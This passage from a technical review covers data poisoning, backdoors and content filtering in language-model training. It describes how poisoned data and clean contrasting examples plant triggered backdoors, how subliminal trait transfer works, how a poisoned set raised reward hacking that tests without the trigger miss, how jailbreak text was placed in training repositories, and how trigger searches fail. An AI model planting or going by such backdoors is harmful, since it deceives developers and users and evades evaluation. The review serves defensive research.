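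Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. The filter would delete about 6 million clean documents from this corpus at 0.06%, the lowest false-positive rate in the tests, and about a billion at 10.6%. A few hundred poisoned documents would be too few to form a visible second peak in the curve of scores, so the program couldn't use the curve to find a threshold that separates them from clean ones. The length limit would also stop protecting clean text, because nearly every web page has far more than seven tokens and the model learns to predict all of them. Zhao and colleagues tested the filter only in fine-tuning on example answers and say that its use in pretraining needs further study.

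Spectral signatures and CUBE would also be awkward to use in pretraining because both train a model on the suspect data before filtering it. Applying them to the full model would mean doing most of the training twice. A developer could use a smaller model instead, as CUBE does, but web pages still have no labels to sort them by.

### Tracing a bad answer back to its samples

Sometimes a developer learns of a bad behaviour before finding the training samples that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text then let users get around the model's safety rules. Developers can use data attribution to search for the training samples that did most to cause such a behaviour.

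One approach is to compare the gradient for the bad answer with the gradient for each training sample. The developer multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the products. A large total means that training on the sample pushes the model towards that answer. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses this as one of its methods.

Methods based on ordinary gradients can fail when clean and poisoned samples are very alike. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples by adding a short trigger and changing the tone of the answer. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, these methods did poorly at finding the 250 poisoned examples. The paper's own method, which traces the answer through the model's internal vectors, found them with nearly 100% precision.

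A method could do well on that test just by finding every example with the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* uses a harder test, with 500 harmful examples that combine a trigger, a particular context and a wrong answer, and 500 harmless examples that also contain a trigger. A developer needs to remove only the harmful ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies attribution to damage that involves no trigger, tracing a decline in a model's safety back to the training data.

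Rare poison is less of a problem for attribution than for a filter, because attribution ranks samples and people can read the first few hundred before deleting anything. But attribution starts from a bad answer that somebody has noticed, so it can't trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

Both filtering and attribution need the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers cases where an attacker has deleted the poisoned samples, or where an auditor has an open model but none of its data. The auditor must then try to elicit the backdoor from the model itself. Some of the poisoned models in the study showed signs of poisoning without the trigger, either by scoring very differently on tests of truthfulness or by becoming easier to jailbreak.

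## Poisoned data that looks harmless sample by sample

Filters that score samples one at a time can catch poison only if each poisoned sample has something clean samples lack, such as an odd word, a wrong answer or an unusual gradient. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data with no visible trace of them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

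### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to be misaligned, that is, to give harmful or hostile answers, also passed this behaviour on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

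Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). One proposed explanation is that, within a model, making certain numbers more likely also makes certain unrelated words more likely. These links differ between models, but a student with the same starting weights as the teacher shares them, so copying the teacher's numbers also moves it towards owls.

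Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other subjects, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large (18 points) when the sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

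Subliminal learning also seems to be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect was weak when this set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when all the model's weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

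The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained agents on filtered records of another agent's work. In one set-up, unsafe behaviour rose by 34 points despite a keyword filter and an automated auditor, though the results varied a lot between training runs.

A related attack can cross between model families, so a shared starting point isn't always necessary. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences that clean or filter the data in *Phantom Transfer*, and none stopped the attack reliably. A judge given a full explanation of how the attack worked flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed, but this is weak evidence against them because the datasets in the main tests were entirely poisoned, leaving no unusual minority to find.

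*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a possible defence called STIFLE, which is meant to find and block a subliminal trait without knowing in advance what it is. The researchers tested it on only one model, with 7 billion parameters. The method also assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which a backdoor is designed not to do.

### Clean data that makes a backdoor stronger

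Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data made the poison work. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. Developers might instead expect clean data to dilute the poison or, at worst, to make no difference, as in the 250-document experiment.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. A program kept only correctly formatted lists, so no answer contained a word of German. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of these lists and asked them ordinary questions.

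| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Answers in German when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 59% |

When the researchers added clean lists to the 5,000 poisoned ones, the models never responded in German to prompts with other names or no name. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because a model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture, still produced no German.

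Removing the names from all the examples reduced the German answers to zero in all nine set-ups tested. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers did the same. The backdoor therefore needed both a feature that only the poisoned examples had and clean examples that otherwise resembled them.

The effect also occurs without a teacher model. In another experiment, a user called Michael got outdated names for American birds in the poisoned examples, while other users got current names in the clean ones. Training on 600 poisoned examples alone made at most 10% of answers to Michael sound as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 72%, although the researchers found that the model judging the answers was lenient.

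The most worrying experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games the test it is scored on instead of doing the task. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking on harmless tasks, under a system prompt that asked for it. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, to stop the behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. The clean examples were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks under a standard assistant prompt.

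Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. That same model's rate was 4.5% under the assistant prompt, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed nearly all of the increase.

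### Why the credit moves to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the data can't show which one goes with German. Let *T* be the share of the German credited to the task and *M* the share credited to the name. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*ₖ clean lists, training looks for the values that minimise

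$$n_p(1-T-M)^2+n_kT^2+50\,T^2+1500\,M^2$$

The first term is the error on poisoned lists, where *T* and *M* should add up to 1. The second is the error on clean lists, which have the task but no German. The last two terms penalize changes to the model. The penalty on *M* is larger because a name is a small part of the prompt, so the model must change more to respond to it. The researchers chose 50 and 1,500 for illustration.

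Suppose there are 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. Crediting everything to the task gives a loss of 50, while crediting everything to the name gives a loss of 1,500, so the task gets nearly all the credit. Now add 100,000 clean lists. Crediting everything to the task now gives a loss of 100,050, because it wrongly predicts German on every clean list, but crediting everything to the name still gives a loss of 1,500. The best values, which usually lie between these extremes, are as follows.

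| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Credit to the task, *T* | Credit to the name, *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the number task, so only *M* affects the answer. The regression also explains why unrelated clean data fails. That data doesn't contain the task, so it gives no evidence against crediting the task.

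Internal measurements of two of the trained models fit this explanation. The model trained only on poisoned lists shifted slightly towards German for every name, though too little to change its answers. The model trained on the mixture shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

The regression predicts that poisoned lists alone never create the backdoor, but about 50,000 of them did so in Gemma, a smaller model from Google. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

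### Testing the final mixture

A dataset that seems safe alone may be unsafe once a developer combines it with other data. Someone who fine-tuned a test model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists would have seen no German. A filter such as GradSentry, which scores each sample's gradient separately, also cannot account for clean samples added later. The developer has to train a test model on the final mixture, in its final proportions, and repeat the test after any substantial change.

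The test questions also have to contain the trigger, so the developer could look for features that appear in only one source, such as a name, a template or a system prompt, and include them in the questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this as a defence. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each dataset and testing that model directly.

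Testing only the mixture isn't enough either, because clean data can also hide a problem. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19 to 25% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. They then added a trigger to those examples and mixed in 30,000 clean ones without it. The rate on ordinary prompts fell to 3 to 5%, about the same as before this training, but with the trigger it was 49 to 54%. Developers should therefore test new datasets both separately and in the mixture.

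These results come from small models and from datasets built for the experiments. The language models had about 4 and 8 billion parameters, nearly all the experiments used LoRA, and none covered pretraining. The German backdoor also appeared in all nine runs that trained every weight of the Gemma model, which is evidence against Nief and colleagues' view that LoRA causes the transfer, but the backdoor later disappeared in six of those runs. It remains unclear how often ordinary training data contains the right combination of poison, trigger and contrasting clean examples.

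### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

In the German experiment, a search for "Michael" would at least find the poisoned lists. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor whose trigger and response were both absent from the training data. They wanted to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained a model on their data. An owner would give the model a secret prompt and check whether the secret response was among its most likely continuations.

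The poisoned samples changed the model's weights in much the same way as training on the secret pair would have. They made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The method worked best in the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, and didn't noticeably lower benchmark scores. Further training on clean data didn't remove the secret.

A developer who discovered such a trigger couldn't find the responsible samples by searching for it. But these samples read like random scraps of text, so they were easy to catch. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a standard quality classifier on them, and it rated every one as low quality. The researchers hadn't tried to make the samples look natural, so this result doesn't show that a filter would catch more natural-looking ones.

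### Testing the finished model

If a developer can't judge the data, the remaining option is to test the model. *ToxScreen* provides about 800 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with known backdoors, for comparing such tests. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests or being negative about a particular person, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one.

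The benchmark compares four ways of searching for the trigger. The simplest, a token look-up, adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The other three methods use the model's gradients to build an input that produces the behaviour, though the paper describes only two of them. One, GCG, repeatedly swaps tokens in a short suffix to make the model more likely to comply. The other adds a second objective based on the model's internal representation of the behaviour. None of the three ever recovered a trigger. They found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

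The look-up's results are better than a real tester could expect, because the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore measured whether the look-up could identify a listed trigger, not whether a tester would have listed it. Testing every pair of the 24,000 tokens would require about 86 billion responses for 576 million candidates. Some triggers aren't fixed phrases. For example, a backdoor may respond whenever a conversation turns to a certain person.

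A high score also doesn't prove that a token is a planted trigger. In one model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour, so the ranking meant little. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the model's weights interact to produce a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers usually weakened this interaction more than jailbreaks did. But the paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the measure needs testing on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

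Questioning a model can reveal poisoning when there is no trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models questions such as what their favourite thing was, and a judge noticed something wrong in every evaluation, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method did much worse on models with backdoors.

China's national standard requires developers to inspect models for backdoors. A developer who used GCG for this inspection would have found none of the triggers planted in the ToxScreen models. A token look-up might well find "Michael" in the German experiment, since it is a common name, but only if the tester counted answers in German.

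## What removing a subject from the data costs

Every filter removes some text that the model could have used. Few researchers have retrained a model without a whole subject to measure that loss. The clearest results come from experiments that removed information related to weapons, or medical information as a harmless stand-in.

### Biology in Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would be safer if they had never learned about biological threats. The researchers trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, such as virology and laboratory methods, which is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, and measured it with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

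Their filter has two steps. The first checks each document against a blocklist of terms that a language model picked out of 24,453 biology papers. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the group that led the work. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the corpus, as 91.58% did in the main phase of pretraining. The second step runs a small classifier on the rest to determine which to reject, so a school biology page that happens to use two of the terms can still get in. This saves computing, because looking up words takes very little and the classifier has to process only about one document in twelve.

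Building and running both steps added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. About two thirds of that was used to have a large language model prepare material for the filter. Running the finished classifier over the corpus added about 0.25%.

The researchers tried the blocklist alone and the full filter, in the main phase of pretraining and in a short final phase that uses more specialised text. The fourth column of the table gives results from a harder version of the test, which doesn't present the possible answers side by side. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

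| Main phase | Final phase | Biothreat questions | Harder version | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
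| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed in the final phase to 4.96%, and the researchers replaced those documents with others that the classifier had approved. The model with the blocklist in the main phase and both steps in the final phase probably did best overall. It scored 9 points above chance on the biothreat questions, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. It lost 0.1 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while both models that had only the blocklist in the final phase lost about 1.7.

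That model's average score on the general tests rose by 1.8 points, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. This is poor evidence that filtering improves a model, though it does suggest that the filter did little general harm. EleutherAI was surprised that deleting about a tenth of the data did so little damage, and now thinks that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

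That conclusion may not hold for every developer. All the models trained on the same amount of text because the filtered ones repeated a little of theirs, and a developer already short of text would have to repeat more. The models were also fairly weak, and a stronger model might lose specialist knowledge that these would not have learned even without filtering.

### Getting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers about the removed subject. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal response to a subject. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats also undid circuit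 breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' biothreat scores.

This resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards, but overcoming it costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text, which may be harder to get than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the makers of the WMDP tests and datasets spent more than $200,000 on them.

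Maiwald and colleagues tested models that predict protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Retraining on the same removed proteins, which the researchers already had, restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

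A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Filtering had removed facts from the model but not its ability to use them when they were supplied, so a chatbot with web search could look up much of what its developer had filtered out. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no defence worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

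### Weapons information at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic models. They put more work into choosing a classifier, and compared six. The one that needed the least compute measured how often a document used names from a list of sensitive terms. Another learned which words and word pairs were typical of harmful text. A third compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in harmful text predicted the document, since the specialised model should predict harmful text better. The others were based on a written description of harmful content, and used either a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with the description.

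The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on answers that Claude had written to harmful and harmless questions. Prompting Sonnet gave the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. That combination slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons instead of reducing it. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the answers Claude wrote, and they chose the small classifier on its own.

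To measure the cost, they trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, one filtered and one not. They reported how much of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing the filtered model kept:

$$\text{relative score}=\frac{\text{accuracy with filtering}-25\%}{\text{accuracy without filtering}-25\%}$$

Accuracy on the weapons questions fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the relative score was 5.8/8.7, or about 0.67. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction would be about 25% or 41%. By the same measure, the best Deep Ignorance model lost 50%, but the models and questions were too different to say which filter was better.

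Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more harmful text but also more useful text. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and plotted the weapons score against each useful ability. At the threshold they selected, 0.939, they found no significant drop in any useful ability. Across the thresholds they tested, filtering didn't seem to hurt performance on prose, code, general knowledge, or the chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics performance got worse at some thresholds and better at others, which looks like noise.

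They did find that an overly aggressive filter mainly harms chemistry and biology, the useful subjects closest to the one they removed. They don't say what share of documents each threshold removed. In Deep Ignorance, that share depended heavily on the threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 in both phases, the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase.

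### Removing words inside a document

Deleting a whole document wastes a lot of text if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical content while keeping biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

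To label the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used Claude to pick out the medical features and kept about 600. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average. They then added any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until there were no more to add. In "insert the catheter", this could mark the whole phrase and not just the last word.

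Labelling the full corpus this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, because the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model may still learn something from the words as context. Applied to political content, removal might hide "the council voted" in the report on the tram vote and leave the route, the cost and the opening date.

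Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at filtering thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were also much worse, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

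Rathi and Radford report that removal made the largest model's training 7,000 times less efficient on medicine. They measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{\text{computing used by the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

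A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model could reach the same level with 1/7,000 of the computing. The difference in prediction quality is much smaller, because prediction improves slowly as computing grows. If ten times the computing cut the loss by 11%, for example, 7,000 times would cut it by about 36%. The 7,000 figure is also rough. The largest model used only about 900 times as much computing as the smallest, so the estimate seems to extend beyond the unfiltered models the researchers trained. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30.

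Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with little loss on the subjects left in the data. One likely reason is that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the details of each subject.

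### Whether a filtered model can learn to refuse

A developer who removes a subject may still want the model to decline questions about it rather than invent answers. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

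Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because the model only has to separate words it trained on from words it didn't. This would also explain why their filtered models could recognise medical text but were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole missing subject, but would find it harder to make it refuse one part and answer another.

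### What carries over to political text

No published experiment seems to have removed political text from a corpus, retrained the model and measured what the model lost. DeepSeek reported slightly lower scores on some tests after filtering contentious material from DeepSeek-V2's data, but it had no unfiltered version for comparison. Ceron and colleagues measured political text without removing it.

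The closest evidence comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorted a web corpus into 24 topics and found that politics made up 7.9% of it. The study trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics, then used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. The predicted best mixture had 9.6% politics for MMLU, a test of exam knowledge, and 5.5% for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Political text therefore seems to help a little with exam knowledge and to matter less for common sense. This is weak evidence, because the mixtures changed every topic at once and none removed only politics.

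The Deep Ignorance blocklist removed about as large a share of documents, with little general harm. A developer with plenty of text could probably do without that much, so the harm from a political filter would depend mainly on what else it deleted. In Wettig and colleagues' scheme, "Politics" covers campaigns, protests and the passing of laws, while history and law enforcement have their own topics. Each page is labeled only with its most prominent topic, so removing "Politics" could leave a long history of a revolution in the corpus. A filter that also removed political text from history and law would be more thorough, but it would delete some of the most useful text for exams. The best mixture for MMLU had three times the usual amount of history and nearly twice the usual amount of crime and law.

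Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. They also tested a filter that misses a lot, by labeling only half of their data. The filtered model was about as good at the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. A filter built on Ceron and colleagues' classifier, which missed roughly 30% of one-sided news articles, might therefore have little effect on what the model learns.

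The results may carry over better to particular events than to opinions. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that filters meant for safety can also be used for censorship. They say keywords can remove specific facts or historical events, but removing a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated model-based filter. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering toxic text has worked less reliably than filtering biology because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a general tendency, such as rudeness, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A protest that only a few pages describe resembles a biology fact, but a political leaning seems more like a tendency, so it might survive the removal of openly partisan text.

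The refusal results are also less encouraging for politics than for weapons. To pass China's national standard, for example, a model has to answer some political questions and refuse others. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at making distinctions within a subject.

Political knowledge would probably also be easier to restore than knowledge of biological threats. Retraining a model on biological threats requires finding specialist papers, but newspapers and encyclopedias cover most political events. A model with a search tool could also find an article about a missing event and discuss it. A government that wanted the model to stay silent would still need to control its answers.

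A small version of the missing experiment, training one model with political pages and one without, would cost about $1,500. Wettig and colleagues have published their labelled corpus, and each of their models with about a billion parameters took 183 hours to train on one high-end processor. The estimate uses the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. However, the ordinary model of that size scored only 30.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so models that small may answer political questions too poorly for the loss to show. Models like those in Deep Ignorance would be a better test, but each would need roughly 90 times as much computing.

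## What removing toxic text costs

Researchers have studied filters for toxic text, which includes insults, threats and obscenity, for longer than other broad content filters, and several teams have retrained models to measure the filters' effect. Their results may be a better guide to filtering political text than results from filtering biology are, because abuse and partisanship both appear on a huge number of pages.

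### Models trained at different thresholds

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. For the toxicity tests they used C4, a cleaned-up part of Common Crawl from 2019. The toxicity classifier Perspective gave each document a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold. They also tried a list of banned words and an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. The last three columns show the percentage change from a model trained on all the data.

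| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
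| Any word on the list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic output but deleted 39% of the data. It also made the model worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to a company that wants to use it to moderate a forum. This happened even though the researchers fine-tuned every model for that task before testing it. Most of the loss was on the hardest examples. The score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a standard test, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a set designed to be difficult for classifiers.

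Having less text may have contributed to the fall in question answering, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't be the whole explanation. Removing 27% of C4 with a quality filter improved question answering by 1.2%, whereas removing 24% with the toxicity filter lowered it by 2.0%. The quality filters also raised toxic output by 7 to 11%. Well-written text can still be crude. For example, books in the Pile, another open corpus, scored high for quality but also had the most profanity and sexual content.

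The inverse filter, which removes pages with almost no toxicity, produced the best score on every test of recognising toxicity and also improved question answering. The gain in question answering may have little to do with toxicity, since the removed pages could include a lot of dull catalogues and forms. The model trained on the remaining pages also produced more toxic text, so this filter would suit a moderation tool better than a chatbot.

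The researchers ran each experiment only once, so differences of about 1% could be noise. They also used Perspective both to filter the data and to judge the output. This probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, because a model trained without text that Perspective flags will tend not to write such text. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise recognising toxicity during pretraining, since they can suppress toxic output later.

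### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training data makes that later correction easier. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They trained other versions on the same amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice.

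The main correction was steering. A program finds the direction in the model's internal vectors that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the vectors away from toxicity as the model writes. The table also includes preference training. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary web text less well.

| Pretraining data | Correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
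|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

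Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the C4 model with strong steering, and it lost much less of its general ability. Strong steering removed nearly all of its toxicity on ToxiGen but raised its loss to 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 without steering.

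The benefit varied with the method. After ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, toxicity on ToxiGen was nearly the same with 10% 4chan text (37.6) as without it (39.3). Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text and less well with more. The researchers also attacked the strongly steered models with GCG, which searches for jailbreaks, using 200 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 38.5% of the time with 4chan text and 46% without it, a gap small enough to be chance.

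Li and colleagues think the explanation is that rare concepts overlap with others inside a model. A model represents many concepts as directions in its vectors, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

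If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may lie close to that of a useful concept, and steering the model away from toxicity then damages the useful concept too. The effect depends on the angle between the two directions. At 30 degrees their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is 0.87, so pushing the model away from one concept pushes it almost as far from the other. At 80 degrees the overlap is only 0.17.

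The researchers demonstrated this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. As they added examples of the rarest patterns, those patterns became less entangled. The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal vectors detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the version trained with 25% 4chan text. This suggests that the model had a clearer concept of toxicity, but it doesn't measure how much that concept overlapped with others.

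One forum and one small model are a narrow basis for a general rule, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right proportion by experiment. The approach is also risky for a model that anyone can download, because a user could switch off the steering and have a more toxic model than one trained on C4 alone.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

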